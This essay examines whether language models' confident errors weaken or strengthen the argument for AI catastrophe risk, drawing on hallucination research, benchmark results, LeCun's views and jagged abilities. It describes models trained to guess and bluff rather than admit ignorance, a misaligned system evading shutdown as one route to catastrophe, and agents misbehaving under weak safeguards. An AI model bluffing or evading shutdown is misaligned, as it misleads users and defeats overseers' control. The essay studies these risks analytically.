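# Whether fluent but unreliable language models weakened or strengthened the case for AI risk

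## What "fluent but unreliable" means, and what the case for AI risk claims

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. Such models underlie ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and most other AI systems the public knows. For several years they have written as grammatically and confidently as an educated person, but they also make false statements, some of them absurd, in the same confident tone. Over the same years, many researchers have come to take seriously the argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some people conclude from the errors that dangerous AI must be far off. Others think the errors hide real ability, or that confident error is itself one of the dangers. Judging between these views requires knowing what kind of failing this is and which part of the argument about catastrophe it affects.

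Fluency is the ability to produce well-formed, natural and confident text, whether or not the text is true. Reliability is how consistently a system gets a kind of task right across repeated attempts, rewordings and conditions. A language model can be very fluent but unreliable, partly because of how developers build it.

### How a language model learns to write

Training has two stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model a huge collection of text, most of it from the web, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words). The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to each token that could follow. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true,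 so a myth that appears in ten thousand documents shapes the parameters just as a well-known fact does.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not dependably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, developers train the model to do both, first on examples of good replies and then with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores are based on which answers people prefer. For programming, the score can come from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests.

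Pretraining alone was enough to produce very good prose. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) compares how successive language models continued the phrase "The meaning of life is". A model based on counts of three-word sequences in *Moby-Dick* produced nautical gibberish, and a neural network from about 2011 did little better. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that made only partial sense. The output of GPT-3 and GPT-4 could pass for a person's.

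Their paper gives useful terms for the abilities language models had and those they still lacked. Formal linguistic competence is command of the language itself, such as knowing that "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" takes "are" and not "is". Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, and some understanding of the situation and other people. In humans, the two can exist separately. Brain areas that respond to sentences show little or no activity during arithmetic or logic problems, and people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess.

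Mahowald and colleagues judged the formal competence of the models of the day to be close to human level in English. Even a model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair 86% of the time, compared with 89% for people. They found the models' functional competence patchy. A model could use the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly and still struggle to infer that if the syntax is better, the semantics is too.

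That second verdict is now out of date. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of scientific research workflows and second on research-level physics problems, and fluent writing alone can't explain those results. But the distinction between fluency and competence still holds, because fluent text is poor evidence of competence. Nearly every model now writes well, so competence has to be measured separately.

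### Why the errors come out confident

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation has a part for each stage of training. For pretraining, they suppose that the training text contains no errors at all and prove that a model will produce some anyway. The proof compares writing with an easier job, that of sorting statements into valid ones and plausible errors. Any language model can do this sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. In simplified form, the result is

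error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − miscalibration

Half the statements in the sorting test are true and half are false, so a sorter that can only guess is wrong about half the time, and doubling that gives an error rate close to one. The two amounts subtracted from it are usually small. One is the ratio of correct answers to incorrect ones, which is 1 to 364 for a birthday. The other is miscalibration, the mismatch between the probabilities a model assigns to statements and how often those statements occur, which pretraining itself tends to remove. So a well-trained base model will generate falsehoods wherever true and false statements look alike, as they do with a stranger's date of birth. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect false answers on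 at least 20% of them. The problem doesn't arise for Einstein's birthday, because the training text mentions it constantly.

Other errors come from how the model processes text. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives text as multi-letter tokens, which don't directly show the spelling. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1. A better model fixes this kind of mistake but not the birthday errors, because there the information is missing. The model can only look up the date or answer "I don't know".

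Post-training doesn't teach models to admit when they don't know an answer, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks are scored. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

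They propose printing a confidence target in the instructions. If the target is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is three points at a target of 75% and nine at 90%. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

I would not be surprising anyone in the field by adding that exams are probably only part of the cause.

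*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters in post-training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so training on their preferences also favours bluffing. The evidence at least suggests that post-training matters. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its success rate before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

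*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites the exam explanation alongside a more pessimistic result, a 2024 mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Such a program would be nearly useless, but it shows that bluffing is not inevitable. Researchers would have to measure how far a more useful system can avoid it.

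### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis runs a test of this, AA-Omniscience, with 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software. The models cannot search the web or use other tools. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all questions answered wrongly. If a model gets 65 questions in 100 right and has a rate of 59%, it has given about 21 wrong answers and has declined or only partly answered the other 14. With a rate of 4%, it would have given one or two wrong answers.

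The table lists results from autumn 2026 alongside earlier ones. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported the oldest figure, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published the two September figures when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In October the firm dropped questions that had become too easy, so figures from before and after that change are not comparable.

| Model | Test version | Hallucination rate | Source |
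|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Original, 2025 | 81% | Jackson and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Before October 2026 | 92% | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Before October 2026 | 51% | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Revised | 4% | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Revised | 11% | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Revised | 55% | Artificial Analysis |
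| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Revised | 59% | Artificial Analysis |

Strong models differ widely in how often they guess. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis' overall index in late October. GPT-6.2 Astra overtook it in November while guessing at five times the rate. Astra also had the second-highest share of correct answers of all models, so a high rate of guessing is a poor indicator of how much a model knows. A model can also guess less without getting fewer answers right. GPT-6 Astra cut its predecessor's rate of guessing by 41 points and gained four points of accuracy.

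Scoring has begun to move in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives 10% of the overall index to accuracy on these questions and a separate 5% to not guessing. But another 10% comes from a hard general exam that still scores a blank the same as a wrong answer.

### What the case for AI risk claims

The case for AI risk is the argument that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. It is older than today's chatbots, and its proponents differ over the details, but one can set out the core as four premises:

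1. AI systems become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.
2. The systems themselves, or the people who use them, aim at something harmful.
3. People give the systems the access and power that such harm requires, for example to computer networks, money, laboratories or weapons.
4. People fail to notice and correct the problem in time.

The premise about harmful aims holds if a system's behaviour steers steadily towards a bad result, whether or not the system has malice or feelings. Researchers call it misalignment when a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended.

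Because the argument needs all four premises, moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it, would give the whole argument about 41%. Unreliability could be relevant to any of the four. When the computer scientist Yann LeCun compares today's AI unfavorably with a house cat, he is doubting its capability. Companies may refuse a model access to anything important after seeing it blunder, or they may grant that access too soon because it is fluent. People have a chance to correct a system when its mistakes are obvious, but they can miss mistakes in polished prose.

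AI could cause a catastrophe in four ways. A system might cause one through its own actions, for example if it is misaligned and evades attempts to shut it down. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance to build a biological weapon. In an accident, no person or system intends harm, but a system controlling critical equipment might act on a false reading. In accumulation, many small errors and dependencies slowly build up in courts, science, news and government until institutions can no longer work properly or correct themselves.

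Accident and accumulation fit the list of premises badly because neither needs a harmful aim, and ordinary error can be enough. The effect of unreliability therefore depends heavily on the kind of risk. A system that often makes mistakes will have trouble carrying out a long, secret plan and may be a poor helper to a terrorist, but the same mistakes cause accidents.

### Why a fluent blunderer came as a surprise

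Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to test machine intelligence through conversation. This was reasonable, because a good conversation can turn to anything, so a machine that kept one up would seem to need knowledge, reasoning and a sense of purpose. Everyday experience supported the idea, since until recently the only fluent speakers anyone met were people. Mahowald and colleagues call inferring thought from fluency the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy, and note that people made this mistake even with Eliza, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s. Many linguists had also doubted that statistics alone could produce complex grammar.

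On that picture, fluent speech would have been a late and unmistakable sign that a machine had general intelligence. Instead, good prose came early, from systems that could not reliably count letters. One can take this as reassurance, because the sign appeared without the danger. One can also take it as the loss of an expected warning, because fluency no longer distinguishes a weak system from a strong one.

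Much of the disagreement comes from failing to separate three things that evidence could change: how likely a catastrophe is, when it could come, and what form it would take. If small slips keep AI systems from finishing long tasks, that is a reason to expect dangerous capability later. It makes catastrophe less likely only if the slips prove permanent, or if people use the extra years to make the systems safer. If companies put error-prone systems in charge of important work anyway, the likelihood of catastrophe might stay the same while its probable form shifts from deliberate action by a machine towards accident. A person can therefore consistently believe that hallucinations delay the danger, leave its probability about the same, and make it more likely to take the form of an accident.

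## The argument that visible errors show AI is far from dangerous

Yann LeCun is probably the best-known scientist to take comfort from the errors. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He was chief AI scientist at Meta before he founded AMI Labs. Hinton and Bengio have since come to fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. LeCun thinks language models are far too stupid to cause one, and that people overlook this because the models write so well.

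### Smarter than a house cat

In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote that people needed to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun answered on X that people would first need at least a faint idea of how to build a system smarter than a house cat. In the same post, reprinted in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun*, he imagined someone in 1925 calling for urgent work on aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers over the oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He wrote that airliners did become very safe, but only after decades of engineering and refinement that could hardly have begun before anyone had invented the turbojet.

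He told the *Wall Street Journal* that October why he had chosen cats. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he said they have a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, some ability to reason and an ability to plan. He said the leading AI models had none of these. In his view, they predict the next word, and they have absorbed so much text that they can seem to reason while they repeat what they have read. He thought human-level AI might well take decades and expected it to come from a different kind of system. TechSpot quotes him blaming the public's alarm on people's habit of assuming that anyone who can express themselves must be smart, the same fallacy that Mahowald and colleagues described.

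*AI and the limits of language*, a 2022 essay by LeCun and Jacob Browning, who works on the philosophy of AI, offers a reason why a model couldn't pick up a cat's abilities by reading about the world. Browning and LeCun describe language as a heavily compressed record of what people know. Reading a musical score is different from hearing the piece, and both are different from being able to play it. A sentence carries little information, and the listener fills in the rest from experience. "The box was in the pen" makes sense only to someone who knows that boxes fit into playpens but not into writing pens. Browning and LeCun argue that a model trained on text gets the compressed record without the experience, so its understanding is real but shallow. The models of 2022, for example, could explain long division without being able to do it. They also had a memory of roughly a paragraph, so anyone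 who contradicted themselves every few minutes could trick them. The essay concludes that a system trained on language alone will never come near human intelligence.

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI system that could threaten humanity would need a model of the physical world, a lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan.
2. Even a cat has these to some degree.
3. Language models lack them. Their fluency hides this, and their blunders reveal it.
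4. More text will not supply what is missing.
5. Dangerous AI therefore requires a design that nobody has yet, and trying to control it now is premature.

### Four years of looking around

LeCun supports the claim about text with a calculation, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (November 2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, each of which takes about three bytes to store. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second to the brain.

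text: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun compares the text used to train a large language model with the visual data a small child takes in, and puts each at about 100 terabytes. A person would need thousands of years to read that much text.

The two amounts are about equal, so comparing them can't show that text is inadequate. If knowledge depended only on the number of bytes, a language model would know about as much as a four-year-old, yet language models can pass law exams. The argument needs two further points. The first is that the supply of text is limited. The 20 to 30 trillion tokens are nearly all the public text on the internet, whereas the child will have taken in another 100 terabytes by the age of eight. The second is that seeing teaches things that writers leave out, such as how a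 cup behaves when it slides off a table.

The obvious objection is that bytes measure storage, not how much anyone can learn from the data. A camera pointed at a blank wall for 16,000 hours could also produce 115 terabytes. Much of what a child sees is nearly identical to what the child saw a moment earlier, while people who write text leave out most of what they saw and keep the part they thought worth telling.

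LeCun's own research supports the objection. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika, he says that nobody can predict a video pixel by pixel, because too many details depend on things the camera has not recorded. He wants systems to learn an abstract description that leaves out the unpredictable details, much as we can use the gas laws to predict pressure without knowing the positions of the molecules. If a good learner has to discard most of the bytes it receives, the total number of bytes is a poor measure of how much it learns.

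People blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else without receiving any images through the optic nerve. Because they still hear, touch things and move around, their example is consistent with the view that a mind needs contact with the world, but not with measuring that contact in megabytes of visual data.

### Whether today's models are harmless

LeCun's argument supports three conclusions: that today's models are not dangerous, that this way of building AI cannot lead to dangerous models, and that safety work can wait. Any of them could be true without the others, but people often accept or reject the argument as a whole.

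A cat is a strange standard for judging whether today's models are dangerous, because cats have everything on LeCun's list and pose no threat to civilisation. Computer viruses have forced hospitals to turn patients away without having any of those abilities. The danger depends on whether a system can do the particular things that a particular harm requires, some of which can be done entirely on a computer.

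In Seoul on 12 October 2026, Yann LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity (박 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also said that AI only replays the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Software is a big exception, because banks, hospitals and power grids run on it, and a system that can do new things with software may also find new ways to break into it.

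Yann LeCun was still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity when he spoke to Forlini (2026) for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The "zero concerns" in the headline referred to a run of incidents in which AI agents (models that use tools to take a series of actions toward a goal) had misbehaved. He blamed these incidents on badly designed safeguards.

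In April 2026, LeCun told an audience at Brown that almost no AI agents could predict the results of their actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In 2024 he had treated language models' lack of a world model as a reason not to fear them, but that same lack becomes a cause of accidents once companies let the models act. His claim holds up best in its narrow form, that today's systems could not take control of humanity. Many people who worry about AI would agree, because their worry is about later systems.

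### What the proofs of 2026 changed

LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would one day match people in every domain, including science. But he says language models are a dead end on the way there, and he told the audience at Brown that in five years researchers might, at best, be convinced they were on a good path. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to build the alternative, so he has a commercial interest in his view, as the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have in the opposite one.

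The concrete limits that Browning and LeCun named in 2022 did not last. Models can now do long division and take in a whole book at once. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

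On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The question of whether VP equals VNP dates from the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of the more famous P versus NP question. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. Both use the same products of entries in the table, but the determinant adds some and subtracts the others, while the permanent adds them all. There is a fast method for the determinant, but the new proofs establish that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent quickly, because the number of steps grows too fast with the size of the table.

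Nobody had written down a proof of either result before, so the models can't have been repeating one. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's 2024 claim that models only seem to reason, or with a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind that IT之家 cites in support of LeCun. Zahavy argues that language models lack the creative leap of human genius, and that an AI system should build physical intuition in simulated environments before it derives formulas.

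LeCun had explained before the autumn why mathematics is different. He told Manyika that a computer can run programs and check proofs, so a system that produces them can rate its own attempts and improve. In most other fields people have to do the rating, which is expensive and always leaves some questions uncovered. When a user asks one of those, he said, a system that had seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid". He also said that a system that generates many candidate answers and uses a second network to pick the best is no longer a pure language model.

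All of this may be right, but it defends LeCun's claim by narrowing it to systems trained purely on text. The narrower claim may well be true, but it has little bearing on the systems that the leading companies are building. OpenAI and its competitors stopped relying on text alone some time ago, and also train models on images and on huge numbers of automatically graded exercises. If LeCun's claim is meant to cover those systems too, the proofs are strong evidence against it.

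Mathematical results don't show that a model could fold laundry or find its way across a cluttered room. In July 2026 LeCun was still saying that robots fall short of a cat, and proving theorems is not evidence either way. A failed proof uses some electricity, and an automatic checker rejects it. A robot can break a glass by dropping it, and it can't practise much faster than real time. Business, politics and much of laboratory science have no automatic checker either. So human-like intelligence may need something that text and graded exercises don't provide.

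It is less clear that an AI system needs physical skill to be dangerous. A system would not need to handle objects to attack computer networks, and one that helped design a weapon could leave the physical work to the people it was helping. Physical clumsiness would be a serious obstacle to a system that tried to operate without people altogether. Browning and LeCun wrote that language models would never be much like us, but a system can be unlike us and still be dangerous.

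### Airliners in 1925

The conclusion that safety work can wait depends on the comparison with aircraft. (John Alcock and Arthur Brown had already flown the Atlantic non-stop in 1919, contrary to what LeCun's post implies, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The comparison has some merit, since engineers learn mostly from real designs and real failures, and someone writing rules for jet airliners in 1925 would have got most of them wrong.

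But the comparison also supports working on safety now. Companies already sell language models and let them act on their customers' computers, so at least some of the systems the comparison likens to aircraft are already in use. LeCun said in Seoul that AI development would be safer than building jets if people set proper safety standards, and they can hardly work out those standards by waiting.

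LeCun's own proposal for a better kind of AI also suggests that people can think about a machine's safety before it exists, since both he and his critics considered the safety of a design that nobody had built. He sketched it in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* and said it could lead to AI that people could control and steer. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* counters that the design could lead to controllable AI only if researchers solve a hard problem in its "intrinsic cost" module, the built-in part that rates how good or bad a situation is for the machine. If those ratings were badly chosen, a system that planned well towards them would be misaligned.

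The deepest disagreement is over whether people will get a second try. Air crashes killed many people, but others could investigate them and improve the next aircraft. LeCun expects the same to be possible with AI. In Seoul he said that AI advances gradually, across many fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear. If he is right, trial and error may well be enough, but if a single failure could be impossible to recover from, at least some of the safety work has to come first. The errors of today's chatbots don't help decide which is true, because they show what models can't do now, not how quickly that will change or how bad the worst failure could be. Bengio replied to LeCun, in remarks also quoted on Slashdot's page, that he hoped LeCun was right but still wanted governments involved, and did not want to leave the public's protection to competing companies.

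### Jordan on a word from science fiction

Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who taught at Berkeley and now works at the French research institute Inria, objects to the vocabulary of the debate. When Cerf (2026) asked him in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* whether "superintelligence" was an absurd concept, he said it was not absurd but was "a science-fiction term". He doesn't mind people discussing it occasionally, but he thinks that using it as the main way of talking about AI does great harm to young people and to the technology.

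Jordan finds no step in Hinton's version of the argument credible. As he describes it, Hinton believes that scientists have figured out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon, that they can then make as many copies as they like, and that pooling what the copies learn would produce exponential growth and so superintelligence.

Some of these steps look stronger than others. Copying is already routine, since a trained model is a file and companies run many copies of it at once. Understanding the brain turned out to be unnecessary, at least for the mathematics described above. Jordan's complaint has force against the last step, from many copies to runaway growth. The word "superintelligence" suggests that intelligence is one quantity that could keep rising. It leaves out which abilities would grow, what would limit them, and how they would turn into power over people who control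 the electricity. Anyone arguing for AI risk should be able to answer those questions without using the word.

Much of the case for AI risk does not depend on superintelligence. A merely capable assistant could help a terrorist, and an accident at a power station would not require superintelligence either. Jordan also blames recent incidents on bad engineering practice, and says that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. This is a fair criticism of the companies, but it is not reassuring, because if the people who build the most advanced systems are careless, they are less likely to notice and correct a problem in time.

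### Fried eggs and the English Channel

Neither man bases his case mainly on silly answers. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, did collect them, and he later changed his mind about where AI was heading.

In June 2022, in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, Hofstadter described questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. The model gave 18 hours and 33 minutes as the world record for walking across the English Channel, and October 2016 as the date when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. Its answers also included the claim that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea. He was arguing against machine consciousness, which he thought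 was at least decades away, but he asked readers not to hold him to that because the world was changing faster than he had ever expected.

Other people soon found that much depended on how one asked. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* reports that GPT-3 would turn down absurd questions if the instructions told it to answer "yo be real" to nonsense. Slides from the National Academies show a similar test by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski. Told to reply "Nonsense" where appropriate, GPT-3 did so for the Channel and the bridge, and still knew where the 1992 Olympics had taken place. (The Channel question may be less absurd than it looks. A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter* pointed out that an asylum seeker had once walked through the tunnel, in about 11 hours.)

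Another commenter defended Hofstadter by arguing that the warning made the test too easy. If a model starts by giving each question a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense, it needs evidence that favours nonsense by about 40,000 to 1 to raise that chance to 80%, which takes a good grasp of bridges and countries. If the warning raises the starting chance to one in three, evidence of 8 to 1 is enough, and a crude clue such as "Obama" appearing near "prime number" could provide that. In one reader's test, the warned model also dismissed a sensible question about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents. So Hofstadter had probably found a real weakness, though a smaller one than he thought. By the end of the year, ChatGPT was handling his questions without any warning.

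A year after the essay, Hofstadter said in an interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, that the progress of AI terrified him. He said models still made too many mistakes to be called more intelligent than people, but he thought they might become so very soon. He had once expected machines to need hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. Then they beat people at chess and later at Go, and began to translate and to answer difficult questions sensibly. He could not say whether AI would eclipse people in five years or twenty, and he thought it conceivable that it would destroy humanity.

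Hofstadter still did not trust what the models wrote. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his warning that treating such systems as reliable authorities is a deep mistake and could damage the idea of truth. But by 2023 his attention had moved from GPT-3's errors, which he took in 2022 as a sign of emptiness, to how fast the list of things machines couldn't do was shrinking.

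### When an error counts as evidence

People could draw opposite conclusions from the same transcripts. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Scott Aaronson recalls an email exchange about language models among writers and scientists. Pinker, Hofstadter, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

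Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives a way to tell whether an AI's blunder should change anyone's view of the risk. It works with odds, so a 30% chance becomes 30 to 70.

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose someone in 2022 thinks there is a 30% chance that successors of current models will be capable of causing a catastrophe within ten years. (The numbers are invented.) A model then gets a stranger's birthday wrong. People who expect dangerous AI soon didn't expect models to know every stranger's birthday by now, so they might have given such an error a 95% chance. People who don't expect dangerous AI might have said 98%. By Bayes' rule, the error lowers the 30% only to 29%. It does little to settle the dispute because both sides expected it.

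Suppose the same person had asked in 2022 whether a language model would prove a famous open conjecture by the end of 2026. People who expect danger put the chance at 40%, while others put it at 5%. The lack of a proof would have been real but fairly weak evidence of safety, lowering the person's probability of danger from 30% to about 21%. Since proofs did come, that probability rises to about 77%.

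LeCun could reply that mathematics is a special case, because computers can check proofs, and that success there is weak evidence of general ability. That would be a reason to think the 5% is too low. If someone who does not expect danger would still have given the proofs a 25% chance, the 30% rises only to about 41%. How much the proofs should change a person's fears therefore depends a good deal on whether that person already saw mathematics as a special case, and LeCun can point to what he told Manyika as evidence that he did.

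An error is reassuring only if the people who fear AI expected models to get that kind of thing right by now. A failure that survived years of effort to remove it could qualify, especially if it affected an ability that a catastrophe would require, such as completing a long plan. Whether a robot that is clumsier than a cat is reassuring depends on the danger a person has in mind. Someone who mainly fears attacks on computer networks never expected robots to be agile by 2026, and learns very little from seeing one fall over. For someone who imagines machines running their own factories and power stations without human help, the robot's clumsiness is a good reason to expect that to happen later.

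## Uneven abilities and the problem of judging how dangerous a system is

People draw broad conclusions from a falling robot or a chatbot that can't spell, because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can prove a theorem can also tell which of two decimals is larger, so an employer who learns one thing about a candidate can guess many others. But an AI system can be expert at some tasks and fail at others that look similar or easier to people, a pattern that researchers call uneven or jagged abilities. This makes it hard to judge how dangerous a system is from either its successes or its failures.

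### From a jagged frontier to jagged intelligence

The image of a "jagged technological frontier" comes from a field experiment on consultants using AI, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven colleagues published in September 2023. AI did some tasks easily but could not do others that seemed about as difficult, so a consultant could not tell from a task's apparent difficulty whether to trust AI with it.

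In July 2024, Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers at OpenAI, posted that he had come up with nearly the same phrase, "jagged intelligence", to describe models that could solve complex maths problems but answer wrongly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger. Mollick replied three minutes later with a link to the consultant study, and Karpathy admitted he might have come across it before. O'Toole (2026) reprints the exchange in *Phrase*, a note for the American Dialect Society.

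By comparison, Karpathy said, a person's knowledge and problem-solving skills are closely correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood (quoted in Metz, 2026, *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*). By April 2025 Mollick was writing of "Jagged AGI", in a passage that Willison (2025) reprints. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that is about as able as people in all areas.) Mollick meant systems that were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that it often took an expert to find out which areas those were.

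In June 2026 *The Yale Review* published *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay by Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute. She wrote that the strange failures had not gone away as the systems improved. She argued that exams designed for people rest on assumptions that hold for people, such as that the candidate has not memorised a large part of the internet. A high mark in a bar exam may therefore predict much less about a model's work than about a human lawyer's.

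Mitchell uses this mainly to warn against overrating AI, and her warning is sound. But if a model's success on one task is poor evidence of how it will do on the next, then its failure on a task is poor evidence too.

### Where the unevenness comes from

One cause of this unevenness is the reinforcement learning described earlier, which works best where a computer can check the answers. In Metz's article, the economist Joshua Gans warns that coding has excellent feedback and is not representative of everything AI does.

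Pretraining text is also uneven. The internet records what people do on computers in much more detail than what they do with their hands. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, built a small model that shows how a gap in the data becomes a gap in ability.

Bhatia used the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. He invented a tiny language in which each sentence lists the starting board in 16 symbols, names the tile that moves at each step, and ends with a full stop when the puzzle is solved. He generated a million random boards, had a conventional program solve each one, and trained a small model of the same type as ChatGPT to predict the next symbol.

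The model became very good at the puzzle. It played the same moves as the conventional program on 2,996 of 3,000 new boards, and solved two of the other four by a different route. It cannot have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements and the model had trained on a million of them.

Then Bhatia gave the model a board that was one move from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already in order, where it only had to write the full stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

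The fault lay in how he had chosen the boards. Random boards are nearly always thoroughly scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. A training set of a million boards would therefore probably contain none. (Every solution passes through a nearly finished board just before its last move, but the model had met those boards only after a long run of moves and never written out at the start of a sentence.)

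Children learn the easy boards first. An examiner who tested this model the way one tests a child, starting with the easiest board, would conclude that it couldn't play at all. The model is only a toy, and Bhatia could presumably have fixed it by adding some easy boards to the training data. Companies that build large models can also add missing examples once they know what is missing, but that is much harder to discover when the subject is everything people write about.

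Even with plenty of data, a model may learn a shortcut that works until some detail changes. Mitchell describes a neural network that very accurately distinguished malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. The network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers often appeared beside malignant lesions in the training photographs but not beside benign ones.

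In 2025, researchers at Apple tested whether language models take shortcuts in arithmetic by adding irrelevant details to school word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. A solver that has learned from thousands of exercises to use every number in the question may subtract the five and answer 185. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse when such details were added.

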